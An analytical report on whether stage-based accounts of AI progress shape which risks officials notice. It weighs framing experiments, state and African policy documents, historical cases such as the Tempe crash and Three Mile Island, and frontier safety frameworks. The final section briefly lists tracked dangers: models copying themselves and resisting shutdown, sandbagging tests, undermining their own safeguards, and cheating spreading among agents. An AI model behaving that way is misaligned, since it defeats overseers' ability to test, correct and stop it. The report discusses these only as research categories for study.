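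In two of the experiments, Steen and colleagues asked people about policies both before and after they read the report. Support for enforcement rose from 1.16 to 1.44 among Dutch participants and from 0.75 to 1.15 among Americans, whichever version they read. Reading about crime seemed to matter more than the metaphor, although the question had also changed, from asking about crime in large cities generally to asking about crime in the city in the report.

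Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that people had come to see one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, differently. On a scale from 0 (social reform) to 100 (enforcement), its average rating had fallen from an earlier 59 to 37 in 2014. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted neighbourhood watch as reform, they found the metaphor effect in the data from the 1,026 people.

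Reclassifying an answer after seeing the results can help researchers find the effect they hope for. But Thibodeau and Boroditsky also ran two new experiments and reported the effect in both. One of them, with 521 people, offered only street patrols or educational reform, so the disputed answer, neighbourhood watch, could not have produced the result.

An independent test in Germany was inconclusive. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) found more support for enforcement among people who read about a beast, but only after excluding the 26% of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally. The result also relied on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

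Metaphors probably have a small effect on what people think should be done about crime. But that effect can depend on how researchers classify one answer, so it is weak evidence that a word such as "colleague" influences government decisions.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

In stage narratives, extinction usually appears in the last stage, as a danger of superintelligence. If thinking about that stage makes people care less about the earlier ones, news about extinction risk should reduce concern about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Critics of AI companies often say it does.

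Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether stories about AI change which risks people worry about. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, another read five about its immediate harms and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the three sets would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated which outcomes AI could cause, how likely they were and how much they would matter.

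The table shows how the ratings of people who read the catastrophic headlines differed from those of the control group. A dash marks a measure missing from the study's reported results.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12, uncertain |
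| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36, uncertain | +0.07, no clear effect |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, no clear effect |

The headlines made catastrophe seem more possible, and in Study 1 they made immediate harms seem more possible too. The exception was Study 2, where people who had read about catastrophe thought immediate harms would matter less (−0.42). Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will produce some differences by chance. After they corrected for this, the p-value was 0.051, just above the cut-off for statistical significance. There was no such drop in Study 3, which had more participants.

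The experiments found no consistent distraction. This is good evidence against a large effect on the public, but it does not rule out a small one, so the paper's title is a little too firm.

People could also give every risk a high rating. Someone can rate both extinction and biased hiring software at 9 out of 10, but an official with one analyst has to choose which of them the analyst will study. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank the risks, but their article concentrates on the ratings. Naming a risk in a questionnaire also reminds people of it. The drivers who underestimated ignition faults would presumably have rated them as a serious cause of breakdowns if asked about them directly.

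In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked which message in each set would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition, and which least likely. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. The study was part of an effort to mobilize the public, so it measured willingness to act, not which risks people had noticed. But legislators respond to voters, and if voters write to them mostly about jobs and children, that could influence their priorities more than any account of AI progress.

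### Humanlike words and explicit warnings

The popular sequence of tool, colleague and intelligence describes AI in increasingly humanlike terms. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language like this changes people's views. They edited published articles about large language models and recommendation systems into two versions each. Nobody fully understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do" in one version, or "the mechanisms behind them" in the other.

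Each participant read seven or eight pages and answered questions before and after. The questions covered who is responsible when AI does harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety tests work and whether AI is good for society. A separate group read articles that warned of AI's dangers. After Hou and colleagues removed people who did badly on a reading test, 815 participants remained, including 97 in the warning group.

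They analysed the answers with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses account for the same data:

Bayes factor = P(data if there is an effect) / P(data if there is no effect)

A Bayes factor of 1 favours neither hypothesis. A Bayes factor of 10 means the data are ten times as probable if there is an effect as if there is none, and 1/10 means the reverse. Multiplying the prior odds of an effect by the Bayes factor gives the updated odds.

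When Hou and colleagues combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of humanlike wording on 12 of the 13 measures. It was inconclusive on the other, which was about whether AI will equal human teachers. The warning text did change some views. It made readers more negative about AI's effect on society (Bayes factor 147,324) and less confident in safety testing (Bayes factor 36.87). If a reader had thought there was only a 10% chance that the warnings would reduce confidence in testing, or odds of 1 to 9, multiplying those odds by 36.87 would raise them to about 4 to 1, a probability of about 80%.

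The enormous first figure means that the change was very unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't measure how large the change was. The analysis also compared the warning group's answers only with their own earlier ones, not with a control group's. The finding about safety testing is less secure than the one about society, because the questions before and after were different and everyone got them in the same order. Some of the drop in confidence might therefore have come from the questions.

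The warnings seemed to have little effect on views about other subjects, so a frightening text does not necessarily make people more worried about everything in it. The data were seven times as probable if views on whether AI will replace human work had stayed the same as if they had changed. The result was inconclusive for loss of human control, a central worry in much writing about catastrophic AI.

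Together with the crime experiments, these results suggest that the content of an account matters more than its vocabulary. Replacing "colleague" with "software" in a briefing would probably change little, at least at first, though Hou and colleagues point out that small effects could build up over years of hearing the same language. Changing which dangers the briefing describes would probably matter more, and a stage narrative affects that choice whenever its author lists the dangers stage by stage.

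### Experts who see AI as a tool

People who work on AI also differ in how they picture it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students and found two clusters of belief. People who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. People in the other cluster expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe.

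Among surveyed experts who knew the term "scalable oversight", which refers to methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of those less familiar with the term. Since agreement varied with knowledge, it would be hasty to conclude that the word "tool" makes experts complacent.

The gap may exist because learning about safety research makes people more worried, or because people who are already worried are more likely to read it. Occupation could also matter. Roughly one participant in ten was a safety researcher, and this group strongly rejected the idea that people can always turn AI off. Their average agreement was 1.29 out of 5, compared with 2.93 among academics. Only about a quarter of all participants knew the term well, so a small number of safety researchers could account for a good part of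 the gap.

The link between seeing AI as a tool and feeling safe is even harder to interpret. Someone who has concluded that AI will have no goals has good reason to think it won't resist being turned off. In that case, "tool" is shorthand for a conclusion they had already reached, not the cause of it.

Field also ran a small experiment, which is better suited to finding causes. Participants read one of four randomly assigned texts and then answered the same questions again. One text came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which charts AI progress from a preschooler to an automated researcher. Another was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. None of the texts produced a statistically significant change in participants' answers.

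The excerpt from Aschenbrenner, a vivid account of the near future, is the closest thing to a stage narrative in any of these experiments. But only 87 people reached that part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so Field could have detected only a large effect. The participants already had views about AI, and a few minutes' reading was unlikely to change them. A legislator who is new to the subject might be easier to influence.

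### Politicians and policy documents

Some direct evidence shows that politicians are susceptible to framing. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), Lior Sheffer and colleagues gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians' willingness to take a risk depended strongly on whether the problem described outcomes as gains or losses. Across the tasks, they were at least as prone to common errors of judgment as people outside politics. They were also more likely to keep a policy when the researchers presented it as the existing one, which might make a scale of AI progress hard to replace once a government has adopted it.

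So experience in office does not seem to protect people from this kind of framing. But Sheffer and colleagues reworded the same facts, whereas stage narratives differ in which facts they include. In practice, politicians also rarely make decisions about AI without hearing from advisers or opponents who describe the problem differently.

Policy documents show which risks officials chose to write about. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares reports by AI committees in 18 US states with 65 source documents for the AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of AI risks. The table gives the share of documents in each group that mention each risk.

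| Risk | Research literature | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits | 41% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
| Risks from many AI systems interacting | 3% | 0% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
| AI that works less well for some groups | 17% | 50% |

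(The paper's text gives 13% instead of 16% for cyberattacks and weapons. Three reports out of 18 would fit the figure in the table.)

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committees, because the research documents exist to classify risks and the committees had other things to write about. But that cannot explain the whole pattern, because the committees mentioned some risks more often than researchers did. They wrote a good deal about harms that people already experience, but little about dangers from more capable systems or about gradual losses of power and agency. The row about interacting systems shows that researchers can neglect a risk too.

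Nothing suggests that a stage narrative caused these gaps. The Illinois report compared generative AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which seems closer to Kapoor and Narayanan's view of AI as normal technology than to a series of levels. States are also responsible for schools, hiring rules and public services, so it makes sense for them to focus on harms there. Committees also heard a great deal from industry. In New Jersey, for example, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from companies and only three from civic groups.

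African governments are a different case because they have a strong shared story about AI. For *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches and public statements by African governments and the African Union, along with national AI strategies. Many officials hope that AI will let their countries leapfrog, or skip steps that richer economies went through, as mobile phones let people do without landlines. This is a stage narrative about economies rather than AI systems. Iluobe and Selvan think it can create blind spots. The documents often discussed disinformation, privacy and job losses, but rarely the concentration of power or dependence on foreign technology.

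Their own ratings make this explanation doubtful. All 13 national strategies they rated put a high emphasis on development, but attention to safety was low in six and high in two, Nigeria and Morocco. The shared emphasis on development cannot explain why the strategies differ on safety. It might still explain why nearly all of them neglected the same long-term risks, but so might a shortage of money and staff. Iluobe and Selvan say scarcity explains only part of the neglect, since some of the dangers are already present and technology companies help to set the agenda.

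The World Health Organization's (WHO) writing on AI is close to the opposite of a stage narrative. Tucker (2025), in *WHO and artificial intelligence*, analysed eight documents in which the organization looked ahead to new technologies. They contained 34 passages about particular uses of AI, such as discovering antibiotics, and only three about AI as a sweeping force or a humanlike intelligence. None mentioned superintelligence or general-purpose AI. The documents gave useful detail about poor data, bias and unreliable infrastructure, so an account without stages can also draw attention to some risks and omit others.

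Tucker suggests that the WHO preferred specific uses partly because it has authority over them, which fits the view that incentives determine what people notice. The preference may also have arisen because the process screened out technologies that seemed unlikely or unimportant, and because six of the eight documents date from 2021 or 2022, when few people outside the field were thinking about general-purpose AI. Tucker also classified the passages alone, so another reader might have counted them differently.

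These studies give some support to the claim that decision-makers overlook certain risks, though a committee may have discussed a danger and left it to another body. The studies cannot show that a way of describing AI caused an omission, because nobody assigned the descriptions at random.

### The missing experiment

None of the studies cited here gives officials different accounts of AI progress and then measures which risks they list. This experiment would be fairly simple to design, but recruiting officials would take work.

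The participants would be legislators' staff, regulators and other officials who may have to act on AI. Researchers would randomly give each of them one of four briefings of equal length, all about the same AI systems:

- a stage narrative, such as OpenAI's five levels;
- the same narrative with a sentence warning that some serious risks belong to no stage;
- a profile of what the systems do well and badly, without stages;
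- a description of how people use the systems, also without stages.

A fifth group would read about an unrelated subject, to show which risks officials would have listed anyway. None of the briefings should name any risks, because the experiment would then test whether people remember them.

Officials should first answer an open question: "Which risks from AI should your office prepare for over the next three years?" They would then divide 100 days of staff time among risks, including a category for anything not named. Before the experiment, a separate panel would decide which risks fit a stage. People who did not know which briefing each official had read would then sort the answers. The main measure would be the share of officials who listed at least one risk that fits no stage, such as a gradual loss of human influence or cheating that spreads among AI agents.

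The number of participants needed depends on the size of the effect. If the effect were as large as in the crime experiment about what to investigate, where the shares were 40% and 22%, about 100 officials per briefing would give an 80% chance of detecting it. If it were half as large, with shares of 40% and 31%, the researchers would need about 440 per briefing, or 2,200 in all. To recruit fewer officials, a first study might compare only the stage narrative with the profile of abilities.

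Critics of stages would be right about these officials if those who read the stage narrative listed fewer risks outside the stages than those who read the profile. Defenders would still have a good answer if the stage group listed more of these risks than people who had read nothing about AI. If the one-sentence warning removed the difference between the stage and profile groups, there would be little reason to give up stages, since adding a sentence is easy.

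The same experiment could test the view that incentives matter more than the account of AI progress. Researchers could tell half of each group that their office would have to pay for dealing with any risk they listed. If this shortened the lists much more than changing the briefing did, incentives would be the bigger problem.

Reading a story once may not influence people as much as hearing it for years. Researchers could partly address this by repeating the briefings over several months and asking the open question again at the end.

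## What staged accounts of earlier technologies brought to notice and what they missed

People have described technology and the economy in stages for far longer than any experiment on briefings could run. History is therefore the best evidence on the effects of long exposure to such accounts, although nobody assigned the accounts at random.

Two of the most influential staged accounts came from economics. In *The Stages of Economic Growth*, Rostow (1960) placed every society in one of five categories: traditional society, the preconditions for take-off, take-off, the drive to maturity and the age of high mass consumption. Rostow, an economic historian who later advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson on national security, insisted that the stages were "not merely descriptive". Todaro and Smith (2014) explain in *Economic Development* that, under the theory, every country must pass through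 the stages.

The Brazilian economist Celso Furtado made the main objection to Rostow's scale. According to Macmillan's *Modernization, Dependency, and Development*, Furtado argued that growth in the United States and Europe had made the rest of the world dependent on them and held back its development. Rostow's scale rates each country separately, so it leaves out harm that one country's progress does to another. Scales that rate one AI system at a time leave out the spread of cheating among agents for much the same reason.

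The other account is the linear model of innovation, in which innovation starts with basic research, continues with applied research and development, and ends with production and diffusion. *The Linear model of innovation* (Godin, 2006) traced the model through decades of writing on science policy. Nobody had documented where it came from. In a seminar on the same history, Godin credited W. Rupert Maclaurin, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who in the 1940s and 1950s analysed innovation as a series of steps.

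Critics of the linear model object mainly that innovation often runs in loops or even backwards. Engineers built working steam engines long before physicists had a theory of heat that explained them. *In defence of the linear model* (2010) accepts some of the criticism but finds that much of it depends on loose readings of the model. Godin thought the model had survived its critics largely because governments collected statistics under its headings. An official who has figures for spending on basic research but none for what researchers learn from factories will find it hard to think about innovation without the model.

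Investigators and regulators documented automation, nuclear power and drug trials in detail, so these cases can be studied closely. But cases chosen for their known outcome cannot show how often stages mislead people. If officials had used 100 staged schemes, and five preceded a disaster that could be blamed on a gap in the scheme, a history of disasters would include those five and leave out the other 95. It would also leave out technologies that nobody described in stages, which are needed for comparison. A well-investigated case can show how one oversight came about, and sometimes whether the stages contributed much to it.

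### Levels of automation

The best-known levels of automation come from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed ways for people to control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. At the lowest of its ten levels, a person does everything. At level 5, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time. At level 10, it decides everything and ignores the person.

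Levels of automation drew attention to a real danger. People who only watch a machine tend to lose track of what it is doing, and then do badly when they have to take over. Specialists call this being "out of the loop". Designers had traditionally given each task either to a person or to a machine, and a designer who considers only those two options has no obvious reason to look for this problem. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explains that researchers turned to the levels in between to keep operators involved.

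Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) made the levels more precise in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, where they separated four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and let each have its own level. They also warned that automation changes what people do and can add the work of coordinating with the machine.

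The US armed forces had already begun to use levels of autonomy as plans for developing drones and other unmanned vehicles when a Defense Science Board task force advised the Department of Defense to abandon the levels, in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). The task force argued that a mission involves many functions, so one vehicle can be at several levels at once. A drone might navigate by itself while a person interprets its pictures. The right division of work between people and the vehicle also changes between take-off, the main part of a mission and landing.

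The task force's other reason was that levels made designers concentrate on the computer instead of on how the computer and its operator worked together. This led to brittle designs, which handled expected situations well but needed extra staff whenever something unforeseen happened. Sheridan's levels described who was doing what at a given time, but planners had misread them as a series of milestones.

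Instead of levels, the task force wanted designers to set out which person or computer does each job, how this changes during a mission and what they give up for each improvement. For example, a system that follows its plan more efficiently may be slower to detect that the plan no longer makes sense. The advice had some influence, since *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing to the defence industry, cited the new framework.

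The task force had reviewed many of the department's own studies, so its opinion deserves weight, but it did not compare projects that used levels with similar projects that did not. Its concerns also differed from those of critics of AI stages, since it wanted the armed forces to use more autonomy and complained that levels fed exaggerated fears of machines acting without control. Its report is good evidence that levels can draw attention away from how people and machines work together, but poor evidence that they make people feel too safe.

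### The Tempe crash

In 2014 SAE International, an engineering standards body, published the levels for self-driving cars that Morris and colleagues later used as a model for their levels of AGI.

| SAE level | What the system does | Who watches the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | the driver |
| 1 | steers or controls speed | the driver |
| 2 | steers and controls speed | the driver, constantly |
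| 3 | drives under certain conditions | the system, but a person must take over when asked |
| 4 | drives under certain conditions and can stop safely by itself | the system |
| 5 | drives wherever a person could | the system |

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted a Volvo with its own experimental driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what happened. (The NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States.)

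| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | What it expected or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | unknown object | standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | vehicle and unknown object by turns | standing still, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
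| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path; held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | bicycle | sounded an alert and began to slow gently |

The system predicted an object's path from its previous positions and a goal typical of its type, such as following a lane. It discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It also did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. Fortune (2019) quoted the investigators as saying that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The system could still have predicted Herzberg's path from her movement if it had consistently recognized her as a pedestrian, but it never recognized her as one.

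Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and it relied on the operator to handle real emergencies. But the operator was streaming a video on a phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

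The death in the Uber crash happened during testing, as did the harm in the recent AI incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A stage usually describes what a technology will be when it is finished. Investigators said the Uber system was meant to be level 4, but on the night of the crash it needed constant supervision, as a level 2 system does. An official who heard "level 4" might reasonably have thought that the person in the car hardly mattered to safety.

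The supervisor's attention is also likely to get worse as the system gets better. Research that the NTSB reviewed shows that people detect a machine's failures less reliably when failures are rare. The danger from an inattentive supervisor can therefore grow while a car stays at the same level of automation.

Still, there is little sign that the levels caused anyone to overlook these risks. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety culture, the state's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there as contributing factors. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators had met people crossing away from crosswalks, and the company's training covered this hazard, so someone at Uber clearly knew about it. But the company had no safety department, and its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also served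 as safety manager.

A company unaware of the SAE levels could have made the same choices as Uber, since each had an ordinary practical reason. Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking because the two radar systems might interfere with each other. It cut the crew from two operators to one about five months before the crash, after a new tablet made note-taking easier. Supervisors had cameras in the cars but rarely looked at the recordings.

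Arizona's rules are a stronger reason to blame staged thinking. Seventeen days before the crash, the governor ordered companies testing empty cars to declare in writing that the cars met federal standards and could stop safely after a failure. Companies testing cars with a person inside only had to follow existing laws, so Uber did not file a declaration. The state seems to have assumed that serious risk would begin when cars were tested with no one inside.

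Even so, the declaration would probably not have saved Herzberg, because the state had no process for checking what companies wrote. California also required more of companies that tested empty cars, but even to test with a person inside, a company needed a permit, trained operators and previous testing under controlled conditions. Arizona's order was flawed because it attached almost no duties to the first stage, and a state can avoid that flaw and still regulate in stages.

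### Three Mile Island

Nuclear engineers of the 1960s and 1970s had an ordered list of accidents rather than stages of reactor development, but the list raises a similar problem. A company that wanted to build a reactor had to show that the reactor could survive a defined set of "design-basis" accidents, such as a sudden break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water. In 1971 the US Atomic Energy Commission proposed sorting accidents into nine classes for environmental reviews, with trivial accidents in class 1, design-basis accidents in class 8 and more severe ones in class 9. Applicants did not have to analyse class 9 accidents because the commission considered them so unlikely.

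The accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, began with a small fault early on 28 March 1979, when pumps that supplied water to the second reactor's steam generators stopped. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and the reactor shut down, as designed. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and let cooling water escape for more than two hours. Operators thought it had closed because a light in the control room had gone out, but this showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close.

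Emergency pumps started automatically and would have kept the core covered. But an instrument reading suggested that the system had too much water, and the operators had been trained to fear overfilling it, so they cut the flow sharply. About half of the core melted. Very little radiation escaped, and investigators expected its effect on physical health to be negligible.

President Carter appointed a commission, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. Its October 1979 report found that the industry and its regulators had developed a "preoccupation" with large pipe breaks. They assumed that if a plant could handle the largest break, they need not worry much about smaller ones. The commission explained that a large break develops so quickly that the response has to be automated, while a small one develops slowly and the response may depend on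 people understanding what is happening. Preparing for large breaks had therefore done little to prepare operators for small ones.

Ranking accidents by severity can lead readers to assume that anyone prepared for the most severe ones is also prepared for the lesser ones. That assumption fails when the lesser accidents need a different kind of response. Stages of AI could mislead officials in the same way, since safeguards against a superintelligent system might do nothing about a modest system whose users misread its reports.

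Analysts did consider small leaks, however. The *Reactor Safety Study*, which a team under Norman Rasmussen of MIT completed for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, examined leaks of several sizes. It estimated that the smallest class of pipe break would happen about once in 1,000 years of a reactor's operation, and a large break about once in 10,000. It also found that small leaks and other minor disturbances together contributed more to the risk of a melted core than large breaks did. Even the official rules for emergency cooling, adopted in 1974, required companies to calculate the effects of breaks of different sizes, though mainly to identify the worst.

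There were more specific warnings too. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut the emergency water too soon. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactors at both plants, wrote a memo urging the company to send operators clear instructions. The instructions had still not gone out when the accident at Three Mile Island began thirteen months later.

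So specialists had noticed the risk and listed it, but the people who trained operators and wrote procedures did not act on that knowledge. The commission's finding makes it plausible that the emphasis on large breaks contributed to this, and the case comes closer than Tempe to supporting the claim that an ordered account caused an oversight. But the commission looked for explanations after the event, and it found several others. More than 100 alarms went off in the control room early in the accident, with no way to silence the unimportant ones. The companies and the regulator were also bad at passing on lessons from earlier incidents.

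Regulators also had a reason to distrust the 1975 study. In January 1979, two months before the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary because reviewers had found that the study understated its uncertainties. The same reviewers had recommended using its methods more widely. A more precise scale can't help much unless the people who rely on the old one are required to use the new one.

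A later reform reduced operators' dependence on the list. Before the accident, emergency procedures generally required operators to identify the type of accident and then follow the instructions for it. Afterwards, regulators required procedures based on symptoms. An operator who sees that the core is losing cooling now restores cooling first, whatever the cause. These procedures cover accidents that nobody has listed, provided the instruments show the symptom.

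### Drug trials

Drug trials use stages for a different purpose, to limit how many people can come to harm while researchers find out whether a drug is safe and works. In the United States, phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people and is used to find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 tests whether the drug seems to work and identifies common side effects in up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 compares benefits and risks in several hundred to several thousand patients. Regulators then decide whether to approve the drug, and monitoring patients afterwards is often called phase 4.

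The number of people in a phase determines which harms it can detect. If a side effect strikes a share *p* of patients at random, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* patients is

P(no cases) = (1 − p)ⁿ

The table uses this formula to give the chance of seeing at least one case, for trials of typical size.

| Phase | Patients taking the drug | Harm to 1 in 100 | Harm to 1 in 1,000 | Harm to 1 in 10,000 |
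|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 55% | 8% | 1% |
| 2 | 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 3 | 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% | 26% |

If a harm occurs at a rate of about 3/*n*, a trial of *n* patients has a 5% chance of finding no cases, which statisticians call the rule of three. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular harm, researchers can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A drug with a rate just under that could still harm nearly 1,000 people if a million took it. A trial would need about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case of a harm that affects 1 in 10,000.

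Doctors and regulators keep looking for harms after approval. RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, shows how the trial phases and later monitoring fit together. In trials before its approval in August 1998, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed a dangerous folding of the bowel, compared with 1 of 4,633 who did not receive the vaccine. Chance could easily explain the difference, but officials listed the condition as a possible side effect and asked for monitoring.

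By July 1999 the national reporting system had received 15 reports of the condition, and health officials recommended suspending use of the rotavirus vaccine. The manufacturer withdrew it that October. Later estimates put the risk at roughly 1 in 10,000, and the trial was too small to establish a risk that low. The trial phases left a gap in the evidence, but they did not cause officials to overlook it. The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines tested each in more than 60,000 infants before approval.

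It is easier to agree on when a drug phase has begun than on when most stages of AI progress have, because drug phases describe how far people have tested and released a drug, and a drug enters the next phase only when someone decides to move it there. A company could also release an AI system in phases, first to a few users and then to more, but it could not schedule the whole industry's progress this way.

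The arithmetic also applies only partly to AI. It assumes that harm occurs independently and at random among patients. An attacker trying to misuse an AI model does not choose questions at random, so thousands of harmless conversations may show very little about what a determined person could get from it. Copies of a model also share the same flaws, so one fault can affect many users at once.

Monitoring after approval also has weaknesses. Most systems rely on doctors and patients to report side effects, and Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies found that typically about 94% went unreported. Reports work best for unusual conditions, such as the folded bowels, and work badly when a drug raises the rate of a common illness, because a doctor whose elderly patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect a painkiller.

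American regulators approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. In a trial of about 8,000 patients published the following year, 0.4% of those taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking an older drug, naproxen. Merck, which made Vioxx, suggested that naproxen had protected the other patients' hearts. The company had a strong financial reason to prefer this explanation, but the trial could not rule it out because no patients had taken a placebo. Vioxx stayed on sale until September 2004, when a trial with a placebo group found that Vioxx itself raised the risk.

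## How safety frameworks tie duties to capability thresholds, and what falls outside them

Safety frameworks are the most practical use of stages, because a company is supposed to act when its model reaches a threshold. Their use of several scales instead of one is also a good reply to critics of stage narratives. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of twelve developers and finds that they set thresholds for specific capabilities. A model can be high on the scale for hacking and low on the one for biology, and its developer can add safeguards without first deciding whether the model counts as AGI.

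That deals with much of the objection about uneven abilities. But a danger needs a scale of its own before anyone can place a model on it, and only a few dangers have one. The frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic differ in detail, but all follow roughly the same steps:

1. Choose which dangers to track.
2. Describe how AI could bring each one about, which specialists call a threat model.
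3. Set the level of ability at which this becomes a serious possibility.
4. Test whether a model has reached that level.
5. Apply safeguards if it has, or if it might have.

A risk can drop out at any of these steps.

| Company | Newest version | Dangers with thresholds include |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | version 2, April 2025 | biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves AI |
| Google DeepMind | version 3.1, April 2026 | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
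| Anthropic | version 3.4, July 2026 | chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |

Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its framework as current in December 2026. OpenAI's framework is by far the oldest of the three, and the company said in August 2026 that it would revise it.

### Which dangers get a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the most explicit about how a company chooses. OpenAI tracks a danger only if the risk meets five criteria:

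- **Plausible:** someone can identify a chain of causes by which advanced AI would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- **Net new:** people could not already do the same thing, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021.
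- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible could put it right.

The list has a sensible purpose, since staff who had to track every risk would have little time for the worst ones. But the second criterion, unlike the others, depends on what testers can do, and a danger can be just as serious when nobody knows how to test for it.

In gradual disempowerment, people slowly lose influence over economies and states. This could meet the last criterion, because a slow harm qualifies if it is irreversible, and Kulveit and colleagues think this one might be. The measurability criterion is harder to meet, because a test of one model can't show how much influence people will lose once thousands of companies have adopted it.

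OpenAI keeps a second list, of "Research Categories", for dangers that don't yet meet the criteria. It includes a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, to underperform deliberately in tests, and to undermine its own safeguards. It also includes nuclear and radiological weapons, partly because OpenAI cannot fully study them without classified information. These dangers have no High or Critical thresholds, although some affect what OpenAI must do about a model that reaches a threshold in another category.

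Dangers that nobody has thought of are harder to plan for. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, included a continuing search for unknown kinds of catastrophic risk as one of its five elements. The 2025 version has no such element, and in it OpenAI promises only to review its risk categories periodically and when significant new information appears. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company continues to assess whether severe risks may arise in other areas. It reviews the framework at least once a year, using new research, test results and information from the rest of the industry, and can then change which dangers the framework covers.

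The next step, describing how a danger would come about, excludes more than it seems to. OpenAI considers two main routes to severe harm: a malicious user gets the model to help, or a misaligned model causes it by itself. Neither route covers harm that accumulates as well-meaning people use a well-behaved model. Google DeepMind starts from the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm and defines its thresholds as the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them. It mentions wider "structural risks" only as something that rapid AI research might make worse.

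### The dispute over persuasion

OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of several dangers until April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would stop assessing models before release for their ability to manipulate people, for instance to swing an election.

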